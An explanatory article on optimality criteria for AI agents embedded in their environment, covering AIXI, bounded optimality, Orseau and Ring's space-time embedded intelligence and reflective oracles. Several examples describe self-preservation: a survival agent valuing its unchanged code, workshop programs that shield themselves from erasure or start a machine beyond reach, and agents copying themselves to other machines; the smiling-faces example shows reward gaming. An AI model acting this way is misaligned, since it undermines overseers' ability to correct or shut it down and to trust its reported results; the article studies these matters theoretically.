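# Optimality criteria for agents that are part of their environment

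## Agents outside their environment and agents inside it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a thermostat or a person. An optimality criterion is a rule for ranking agents. Most such criteria treat the agent and its environment as separate things that exchange messages. An embedded agent, however, is made of parts of its environment, is computed by it, and can be changed by events in it. Every physical agent is embedded, since a robot's program runs on a chip that is subject to the same physics as the floor under the robot. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a criterion meant for embedded agents, which scores a program by everything that happens after someone places it in the world. It differs from two older criteria, the Legg-Hutter measure and bounded optimality.

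### Histories, policies and value

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, introduce the standard picture with a small game. In each round the environment tosses two coins, and before they land the agent guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. The guess is the agent's action, and the way the coins land is its observation. The observation and reward together form a percept. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history. The environment is also a rule, which gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action.

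With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the policy "always guess one" earns 1/2 per round on average and "always guess two" earns 1/4. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head 18%, so "always guess two" does better. A designer who thinks the fair and the biased coins equally likely can average over both cases, which gives "always guess one" a score of 0.34 and "always guess two" a score of 0.53. A policy that watches the coins for a while and then settles on the better guess approaches 0.655 over a long game. The Legg-Hutter measure and bounded optimality also average over environments, but over far larger sets of them.

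Rewards arrive over time, so a score also needs a rate of exchange between early and late ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at 0.2 and then earns 1.0. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36; after 1,000 they are about 900 and 936. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γ to the power i. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it lies ten steps ahead and for about 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps ahead. The value of policy π in environment μ is then the expected discounted sum

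V(π, μ) = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, E takes the average over all histories that π and μ can produce together, and Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + … keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Reward is a special case of utility. A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent need not receive that number through its senses. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines an agent whose reward depends on smiling faces in its video feed. A capable agent of this sort could get a high reward by placing a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. A utility function over what actually happens is the designer's standard, and the agent need not represent it.

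### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

Legg and Hutter wanted a score for general ability, so they averaged over every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. They also required that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1, which removes the need for γ. There are infinitely many such environments, and equal weights would not work. Their measure gives simple ones more weight:

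Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all such environments μ

Υ (upsilon) is the score of policy π, and V is now the plain expected sum of rewards. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ to a fixed reference computer U, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

These weights act as a simplicity prior, a sensible set of probabilities for the agent to hold before it has seen anything. For example, almost everyone expects the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. The prior assigns a higher probability to "add two" because that rule takes fewer bits to write down. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the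 evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

The measure favours agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low Υ because it can only play chess, which is a single environment of small weight. A crude learner that tabulates which actions have led to reward scores higher. Υ also depends on the somewhat arbitrary choice of reference computer U. Switching to another computer changes K by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines, but even a 20-bit change in K can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

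The policy with the highest Υ is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter had defined in 2000. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives it in one line:

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ] 2^(−ℓ(q))

Square brackets show what each sum or maximum ranges over. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the current cycle, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.

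The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum includes every program q that outputs exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when U runs it on the actions a₁ to aₘ, and it weights each program by 2^(−ℓ(q)). The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so AIXI learns by excluding programs that contradict them. The round brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from cycle m. They select the best action for that cycle after each possible history, average over the percepts that could lead to that history, select the best action for the cycle before, and so on back to the present. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

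Behind the last sum lies the universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write it as a mixture

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(x)

over every distribution νᵢ that is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate its values from below with ever better estimates. The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to at most 1, with simpler distributions weighing more. The νᵢ are semimeasures, so their probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a program can stop producing output. Since the mixture leaves out no computable candidate, its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable distribution generates the data. Convergence depends on realizability, the condition that the process behind the data is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

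AIXI uses a version of ξ that takes actions as input, where ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability of the percepts e₁ to eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. This version of ξ assigns no probability to the actions.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average under the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. Legg and Hutter give the example of a stranger who points to twenty $10 notes one after another and hands over each note if the player says yes. Unknown to the player, saying yes in the thirteenth round gets him shot. A player who has noticed the pattern says yes and dies, while one not intelligent enough to notice it may say no and live. Another problem arises if AIXI plans a fixed number of steps h ahead instead of planning to the end of a fixed lifetime. Soares describes a button that gives a reward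 of −1 when pressed, 10 after h steps and −100 one step later. An AIXI with that horizon keeps pressing it forever. AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody can build it.

### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian objected that definitions of this type rank policies without regard to whether any machine can carry them out. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed choosing among programs instead of policies.

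Their definition starts from a machine M. At each time step M takes the program, the program's internal state and the current percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. The action may be empty if the program has not finished thinking. M thereby fixes a finite set L of programs that it can run. Each program p in L, running on M, produces some policy, and that policy produces a history in each environment E. If P(E) is the designer's probability for environment E, the value of the program is

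V(p, M) = Σ P(E) · u(the history that p on M produces in E), summed over all environments E

and a program in L with the highest value is bounded-optimal for M. The utility function u is again the designer's.

A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, of which a much smaller number play legal chess. Under tournament rules, at least one of these has the best expected result against a given field of grandmasters. Nobody knows which one, but it exists, whereas no program on that computer plays perfectly. The chess clock also runs while M computes, so the time M spends thinking can affect its result, which is never the case for AIXI.

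### What the world cannot do to these agents

The two definitions connect agent and environment in the same way. In the Legg-Hutter measure, the agent is a function from histories to actions. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, it is a program on a machine, but the environment's next state depends only on its present state and the action, and only M carries the program's internal state from one step to the next. The environment cannot read the program, overwrite its memory or switch it off. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

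In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Unlike Emmy, Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own mind. They list four properties of an agent like Emmy: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

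*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal version. Its example of a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so it can run an agent, whose internal state is the colouring of some finite patch of cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent can again be described as a policy interacting with a separate environment, provided that the cells that can influence the patch within a given number of steps are exactly the agent's input cells. This condition fails if a pattern can drift in from another side and recolour the patch. The grid around the agent has greater capacity than the agent, whatever the agent's size.

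The amount of computation an agent requires is enough by itself to break AIXI's guarantees. AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that analyses which assume realizability do not apply there. A weaker, computable agent has the same problem. Soares describes a predictor that considers only programs that need at most t steps per turn. The predictor needs more than t steps per turn to run them all, and so does any world that computes it, so the predictor gives probability zero to every world in which it could exist.

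In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent's own computation can affect the outcome. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which by design takes a great deal of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat, in which case the reward is 0 for either action.

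No environment in the Legg-Hutter sum can represent this game. Suppose two agents both output X, one on hardware that stays cool and one on hardware that does not. They are identical as functions from histories to actions, so they have the same Υ, but the game gives the first 10 and the second 0. Bounded optimality handles this game a little better, because its definition includes the machine M, and a designer could declare heat to be one of M's outputs, alongside the action. But the designer would have to think of heat in advance, and would need separate provisions for a rival who reads the memory or a cleaner who pulls out the plug.

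In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers the example weak. He argues that if an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn what accompanies them in the environment, including heat. If it has no such control, the game is somewhat unfair to it, though it could still predict from experience of similar situations that it will heat up. This seems right about approximations, at least those that can practise on expendable boxes. But it does not answer Soares's objection to the measure, because Υ still does not distinguish the cool agent from the hot one.

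Wyeth's own version, in which the heat disturbs the agent's hardware so that it takes actions it did not intend, is harder to answer. He also gives a simpler variant, which he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would not learn to stay out, because it plans its actions but never predicts them. Suppose the reward is 1 for behaving properly in the room, 0 for misbehaving there, and 0.6 for staying outside, and that radiation makes the robot misbehave half the time. AIXI values the room at 1, since its calculation assumes that it will carry out the best plan once inside. It therefore keeps going in and receives 0.5 on average. Its past failures only confirm that bad actions have bad results, so they do not lower the value it assigns to the room.

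Wyeth and Hutter propose a variant for this case that recalculates at every step which actions it had meant to take. The agent then treats any difference between those actions and what happened as an effect of the environment, which it can learn about. But the recalculation has to run correctly, and it would also run on hardware in the room.

The best policy for Alexei is the one with the highest value when the game is held fixed and only the policy varies. It is less clear what "optimal" means for Emmy, because she is part of her world and changing her also changes the world. If she and her world are both deterministic, only one of her possible actions ever occurs, and Soares asks what it would mean for the part of the world labelled "agent" to output another. The world may also rewrite her program or stop running it partway through, and then it is unclear whose rewards to keep adding up.

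## Scoring an initial program by everything that follows from it

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring assign a utility to every history that can follow once somebody has placed a program in the world. They rank programs by the expected total, rather than trying to decide whose rewards to add up. Orseau put the idea plainly in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He describes a realistic environment that contains a block of memory, on a computer or a robot, and asks which initial setting of the memory's bits leads to the best expected future.

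Orseau and Ring build the criterion in three steps. They first combine the Legg-Hutter measure with bounded optimality, then allow the environment to overwrite the agent's code, and finally have the environment run the code as well.

### An agent that outputs its next program

Bounded optimality starts from a machine M. Orseau and Ring split M into a reference computer, a limit of τ computation steps per round, and l bits of memory that hold both the agent's code and its working data. In round t, the current program πₜ receives the latest observation and outputs an action and the program πₜ₊₁ to run in the next round. If πₜ has not finished after τ steps, default values replace its output.

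The new program may be an exact copy of the old one, a copy with the latest observation written into it, or a complete redesign. The agent can remember things only by writing them into the new program, because each program receives only the latest observation.

The output can be random, so let πₜ(a, π′ | o′) be the probability that πₜ outputs action a and next program π′ after observation o′. The environment law ρ gives the probability of the next observation o, given the history h and the action a. In place of powers of a single discount factor, Orseau and Ring allow any series of weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that add up to 1. The value of a program is then

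V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, π′ | o′) · Σ ρ(o | h, a) · [γₜ·u(hao) + V(π′, hao)]

where the first sum covers all pairs of an action and a next program, and the second covers all observations. The square brackets contain the weighted utility of the round just played, plus the value of the next program in the situation it inherits. The best self-modifying bounded agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest V before anything has happened, among the programs that respect τ and l.

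AIXI's formula has a maximum at every cycle of the agent's life because it assumes that the agent will take the best action each time. The formula for scoring an initial program has only one maximum, over π₁, and after that it uses whatever the later programs output, good or bad. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that an agent using the final form of the criterion to choose its next version has to treat its future versions as part of the environment. It judges a radical change of design in the same way as a decision to leave its code alone.

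The self-modifying bounded agent's programs can replace themselves, but ρ still depends only on actions and observations, and nothing in the environment can change the code.

### An environment that can overwrite the program

A year earlier, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* had placed an agent's code inside an environment that could read and write it. They called such agents mortal, because a change to the code can leave the agent unable to optimise its utility function. Their simplest example was a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. In one environment, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the penalty has ended.

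The space-embedded agent of 2012 generalises this arrangement. In each round the current program outputs a candidate for the next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. The environment may return the candidate unchanged, flip a bit in it, install an update or erase everything. An action now consists of an ordinary action and a candidate program, and an observation consists of an ordinary observation and an actual program.

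Orseau and Ring then simplify. Since the environment writes the next program, it can write the observation into it, and the candidate can likewise contain the action. Agent and environment therefore only need to exchange strings of bits. If π′ is the string that πₜ outputs, πₜ₊₁ is the string that the environment returns, and h is the sequence of all strings up to and including πₜ, the value becomes

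V(h) = Σ πₜ(π′) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, π′) · [γₜ·u(hπ′πₜ₊₁) + V(hπ′πₜ₊₁)]

with the sums over all π′ and all πₜ₊₁.

An environment that contains the agent's code can also make rewards depend on that code. For each agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run, and a ranking has to rely on an average such as the one under ρ.

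A different difficulty arises when the environment can change the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* describes an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same contents after every step without reward. It gives no reward for the first two steps, and from the third step on it rewards only actions that differ from the agent's second action. A deterministic agent does the same thing whenever its memory is the same, so it never gets any reward. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets an average reward of 1/2 per step. AIXI is deterministic, and in an environment of this kind it would do worse than the random agent. This is a good reason to let the programs in these definitions behave randomly.

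A space-embedded agent can, in principle, predict changes to its own code. For example, it might predict that its human maintainers will give it new sensors or more efficient software. Orseau and Ring argue that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can make such predictions. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

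The setup is still unrealistic in one way, because an outside device computes each program's output and returns it immediately, however much computation that takes. The device could even run an uncomputable program such as AIXI.

### An environment that also runs the program

To remove the outside device, Orseau and Ring change one factor in the equation. The factor πₜ(π′) is the probability that the device outputs π′ when it runs πₜ. They replace it with ρ′(π′ | h), the probability that the environment itself produces π′, given that πₜ is among its contents. The environment now moves twice in a row, once to compute the agent's output and once to respond to it. Multiplying the two probabilities turns these moves into a single one:

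ρ″(π′, πₜ₊₁ | h) = ρ′(π′ | h) · ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, π′)

If the pair π′πₜ₊₁ counts as one new state, and ρ″ takes over the name ρ, only a sequence of states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on is left. The criterion is then

π* = arg max V(π₁), over all initial programs π₁ of at most l bits

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ·u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all πₜ

Orseau and Ring call this space-time embedded intelligence. Actions and observations no longer appear, because the bits of the program affect the next state through ρ in the same way as everything else does. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, replaces the recursion with a single expected sum. With the utility function that Orseau and Ring use, it reads

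V(π₁) = E[γ₂·u(π₁π₂) + γ₃·u(π₁π₂π₃) + …]

where E averages over all the sequences that ρ can produce after π₁.

The law ρ can describe one environment or a mixture of many. Orseau and Ring suggest starting from a universal distribution, since nobody is certain what the true environment is, and biasing it with all knowledge that seems relevant. They also allow ρ to be an accurate model of the real world, though they consider it arguably unrealistic to assume anyone has one. In either case, the criterion takes ρ as given.

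### Four programs in a small world

To illustrate the ranking, suppose somebody installs a program in a workshop. The utility of a step is the share of a full step's work that gets done in the workshop. The nth step after installation has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1), so the weights add up to 1. At the end of each step, an accident may erase the program for good, with probability 0.2 if the program has no shield and 0.05 if it has one.

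The program "work" ignores the danger and produces full output. Its first step contributes 0.1. With probability 0.8 it survives and is back in the same position one step later, when all the weights are 0.9 times as large. Its value therefore satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, which gives V = 0.1/0.28, or about 0.357.

"Always guard" uses half its effort to hold up a shield. It produces half the output and survives each step with probability 0.95, so V = 0.05/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.345. The extra safety does not quite make up for the lost output.

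"Build, then work" spends the first step building a permanent shield, with no output and no protection during that step. If it survives, it works at full output behind the shield. Full output behind a shield from the start would be worth 0.1/0.145, or about 0.690. Starting one step late multiplies this by 0.9, and the risk in the first step multiplies it by 0.8, which leaves about 0.497, the highest value of the three programs. Survival adds no utility in itself, but a program that survives gets more work done.

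"Build, then work" has to contain a design for the shield. Suppose a fourth program, "search, build, then work", has to find a design first, which takes two steps of computation without output or protection. It then builds the shield in the third step and works from the fourth. Its value is about 0.690 × 0.72³, or 0.257. The ranking of the four programs depends on which of Orseau and Ring's definitions is used to score them:

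| Program | Self-modifying bounded agent | Space-embedded agent | Space-time-embedded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Always guard | 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Build, then work | 0.9 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Search, build, then work | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.257 |

Accidents cannot affect the self-modifying bounded agent, so a shield is a waste of time for it. Accidents can affect the space-embedded agent, but the outside device completes its search at once, so searching for a design is as good as having one. The space-time-embedded agent loses two steps of output to the search and may be erased during either step, so searching is the worst of the four choices.

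### Why the time limit goes and the length limit stays

The scores in the last column do not require a time limit τ, because ρ already includes the consequences of slow thinking. A search takes time on the computers in that world, and accidents keep happening while it runs. The program may also be able to speed up its thinking, for instance by moving to a faster processor. Orseau and Ring count it as an advantage of their model that an agent can improve its hardware as well as its code.

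Lewandowski and colleagues make a related argument about systems that keep learning. Researchers often limit such systems by capping their storage, computation or energy use. Lewandowski and colleagues object that these caps can be ad hoc and that they limit the gains from making a system larger, whereas an agent simulated by its environment is limited without them. They also note, correctly, that Orseau and Ring did not consider learning with limited capacity. The criterion scores a learning program by its results but does not specify how such a program should learn.

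Because the environment runs the program, the side effects of running it also count. In Soares's Heating Up game, cracking the box scores higher if the computer stays cool, and taking a single prize scores higher if it does not. The criterion accounts for heat without anyone having to list it as an output of the machine, provided ρ includes the thermometer. The criterion also favours programs that keep Wyeth's robot out of the irradiated rooms, because it scores a program that enters by what the robot then does, including any misbehaviour, rather than by what the program planned.

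The length limit l is needed because without it the best initial program might be infinitely long. In the workshop, if the limit is too small for the shield design, the best program is "work", which scores 0.357. A limit large enough for the design raises the best score to 0.497. If there were endlessly many kinds of accident, a longer program could always contain instructions for one more of them, and no finite program would be the best. Orseau and Ring set l at the number of bits that the programmers are ready to use. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, derives l from the hardware available for the initial program and adds that a finite environment would not need the limit. Such an environment presumably has room for only finitely many programs.

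The length limit applies only to the initial program, π₁. After the first step, the environment determines the program's length, so a short initial program may acquire more memory or copy itself to other machines. For example, "Search, build, then work" starts without a shield design but has found one two steps later.

The length limit also guarantees that a best program exists. There are 2^(l+1) − 1 strings of at most l bits, counting the empty one. Each has a value between 0 and 1, because utilities lie in that range and the weights add up to no more than 1. A finite list of numbers has a largest member, though several programs may tie for it.

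This holds even if no one can compute the values. If ρ is a universal distribution, V is uncomputable, but the highest-scoring program is still a finite string that the environment can run. Orseau and Ring say that the definition of the self-modifying bounded agent is likewise uncomputable, although the agent it picks out is computable. Similarly, the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer can run on that computer even if no one can work out which program it is.

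If ρ and u are computable, the values can in principle be approximated. With the workshop's weights, everything after the hundredth step contributes at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, to the value, so an evaluator could stop there with little error. But with l = 1,000, it would have to evaluate about 10³⁰¹ programs.

### A heart in a grid of cells

Orseau and Ring describe two models of an environment that runs its own agents. One is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a fixed table of rules. One of its several tapes initially holds the agent's program. The machine uses this tape like any other working memory, with no special interface for the agent, and the model extends easily to several agents. Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory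 of intelligence.

The other example is set in Conway's Game of Life. The initial program is a colouring of a square of cells, which measures 100 by 100 if l is 10,000. The cells around the square can be in any state. The square contains a particular pattern, the "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy it. The best initial square maximises the expected time that the heart stays intact, with each time step weighted by γₜ.

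Orseau and Ring note that such an agent may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways, provided that l is large enough. This need depends on ρ. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes if nothing touches it, so if the surrounding grid is always empty, a square containing only such a heart gets the highest possible score. If gliders always arrive along the same path, a fixed obstacle may be enough, such as one of the small Game of Life patterns called eaters, which absorb a glider and then recover their shape. Learning becomes worthwhile only when the threats vary in ways the designer could not prepare the square for.

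Unlike the survival agent, which has to preserve its entire code, this agent can change everything except its heart. The square also doesn't have to represent the utility function or the weights; an eater, for example, can protect the heart without any model of what a heart is.

The heart may also drift away from its original cells, and the utility function then has to follow it. So while π₁ is the initial program, Orseau and Ring suggest reading each later πₜ as whatever part of the environment the utility function evaluates. That part can be the whole environment, even though π₁ is limited to l bits. A designer could then define utility as the number of live cells in the entire grid, regardless of what made them live.

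On this reading, a program can score well without lasting long. Suppose a fifth program for the workshop spends its first step starting a separate machine that no accident can reach, and an accident is then certain to erase the program. The machine does a full step's work from the second step onwards, so the program scores 0.9, far more than "build, then work". If counting stopped when the program disappeared, it would score 0.

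Leuenberger applies the framework to people, with πₜ as the state of a person's brain and the utility as the pleasure minus the suffering in that brain at the time, so he lets u depend only on the current state. A utility function over whole histories, by contrast, can distinguish between cases that look the same at the end, such as an earned fortune and a stolen one.

The choice of window largely plays the role that the agent's boundary played in the older criteria. Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is the agent, where it ends, and what would count as its death. A designer can rank initial programs without answering these questions, as long as the utility function specifies what matters.

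### The case for the criterion

Orseau and Ring argue that their equation describes exactly the goal of people trying to build an artificial general intelligence in our world. Those people can choose some initial bits, but must then accept whatever the world computes from them. The idea won an award for best idea at the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence.

In his interview with MIRI, Orseau says that an agent in the traditional framework can predict that an anvil will fall on its body and leave it without sensors, limbs or rewards. He considers the framework fairly safe to use as long as the agent's skull is unbreakable and the brain inside does not age and is immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. Otherwise, the agent may compute differently from how it expects to. Orseau thinks this matters more for software than for people, because source code is easier to tamper with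 than a brain and future systems will probably face a huge number of tampering attempts.

Some critics find the criterion too general, since it counts any block of bits as a program and seems to lose the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. Orseau replies that the traditional framework also admits stones, which ignore their inputs and always output the same thing. He adds that if an artificial agent can copy itself and spread its parts over many machines, it is hard to say which single entity the agent is. Hibbard also sees the framework's few assumptions as its strength, because it can express any way of embedding an agent and any way the agent may change, but he objects that it offers no method for working out ρ. Orseau responds to the complaint that the criterion is too difficult to use by saying that the difficulty comes from the real world.

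Orseau and Ring acknowledge that this generality has a drawback. Bounded optimality may work better for a chess program or another narrow system, because it keeps actions and observations separate and makes the agent's behavior easier to reason about.

Orseau and Ring's most interesting claim is that a theory of embedded agents can define the best program without first explaining how an agent should reason about itself. An embedded agent affects the world by computing, so if it tries to predict the consequences of its actions, the prediction is itself one of the events it has to predict. Orseau and Ring avoid this loop by ranking programs from outside. They give each program the value it would actually achieve in its environment, which reflects any time it wastes thinking about itself, and select the program with the highest value. That program may reason about itself a great deal or not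 at all. In the workshop example, "build, then work" scores highest without any model of itself.

This works for the definition, which only requires each program to have a value, but it is less clear that it works for a designer who wants to calculate the ranking. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that determine the initial program, such as the programmers, make genuine choices, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. Evaluating programs on a computer in the same world takes time and produces heat, which may alter the future that the evaluation is meant to predict. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the criterion also represents the goal of a self-improving agent choosing its next version. Such an agent cannot rank programs from outside the environment.

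## Optimality judged by the agent's own beliefs about itself and the world

An agent that chooses its own next version has to judge the choice using its own beliefs about itself and the world. One line of research therefore keeps AIXI's general design, in which an agent predicts and plans, but has the agent predict its own actions too. The agent can then learn from experience what it tends to do, just as it learns how its surroundings behave. It counts as optimal if its actions are best according to its own predictions. Orseau and Ring instead score a program by the designer's model of the world.

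### Joint AIXI and the copied action

AIXI's mixture takes actions as input and predicts only percepts. The most direct change is to apply Solomonoff's universal distribution ξ to the whole history, so that each hypothesis νᵢ gives probabilities to actions as well as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. To plan, it needs the probability of the next percept e, given the history h and an action a that it is considering:

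ξ(e | h, a) = Σ wᵢ(h, a) · νᵢ(e | h, a), with wᵢ(h, a) = wᵢ · νᵢ(ha) / ξ(ha)

Here wᵢ is the initial weight of hypothesis νᵢ, and ha is the history h followed by the action a. Joint AIXI picks the best plan under these probabilities and takes the plan's first action.

AIXI updates the weights of its hypotheses only on percepts, while joint AIXI also updates them on its own actions. If one hypothesis gave the latest action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the ratio of the first's weight to the second's grows ninefold before any percept arrives. An action can therefore change what the agent expects from the world even when it has no effect on the world. Whether an agent should make decisions this way is disputed.

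Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. The problem is that realizability fails, meaning that no hypothesis in ξ describes the process that produces the history. The hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, but the agent's choices are harder to compute. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about these choices, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and asked whether the agent would still learn to predict its percepts.

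In their test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. A person would notice this rule within a few rounds. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that joint AIXI's distribution never learns the rule on at least one sequence of actions. As that sequence gets longer, the probability the distribution gives to every reward matching its action falls towards 0.

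This cannot happen to AIXI's usual mixture. The copying environment is one of its hypotheses, with a fixed weight of, say, 2^(−20), and that hypothesis gives every correct copy a probability of 1. The mixture therefore gives the whole run a probability of at least about one in a million, however long the run is. One mixture dominates another if its probabilities never fall below some fixed positive fraction of the other's. The standard convergence proofs rely on domination, but joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's either.

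Since ξ assigns some probability to the history stopping, its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff's normalisation corrects this by dividing each of them by their sum. The normalised distribution learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the adversary picks. It follows that, without normalisation, joint AIXI's distribution keeps assigning probability to the history stopping in the copying environment, rather than coming to expect the wrong digit. Nobody has shown whether normalisation also works for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

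It is also unknown whether joint AIXI's own actions ever cause the failure. The harmful sequence has to be uncomputable, but in the copying environment the best action is always to output 1. This produces a history that a simple program can generate, and the universal distribution learns such histories quickly, so an agent that settled on 1 would be safe there. The negative theorem rules out the usual proof of convergence but does not show that the agent behaves badly.

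### Oracles for programs that consult them

Adding the agent's own policy to its list of hypotheses may not solve the problem, because the policy depends on the list. The addition changes the agent's predictions, which leads to a new policy, and that policy may also be missing from the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, describes the same circularity for two players who try to predict each other. Both cases need a list that already contains the best policies for agents who use that list. Game theorists say that the beliefs of an agent with such a list have a grain of truth, meaning that they give the truth a positive weight.

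Reflective oracles supply a list of this kind. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle takes a program T and a number q, and answers whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than q. T may consult the same oracle.

A reflective oracle avoids the apparent contradiction here because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly the threshold q. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A constant answer of yes or no would be wrong, because the program would always do the opposite. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and neither answer counts as wrong.

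An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions a and b, whose expected values Q(a) and Q(b) are both between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (Q(a) − Q(b))/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. It takes a if the oracle answers yes and b if it answers no. When the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. The agent's policy is an ordinary program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of programs that the agent considers.

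Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Researchers at MIRI then used them to define reflective AIXI, which plans as AIXI does but considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce, including those that contain other reflective AIXIs. In these environments, realizability holds, meaning that the true environment is among those each agent considers, and the agents' predictions of each other converge to the truth.

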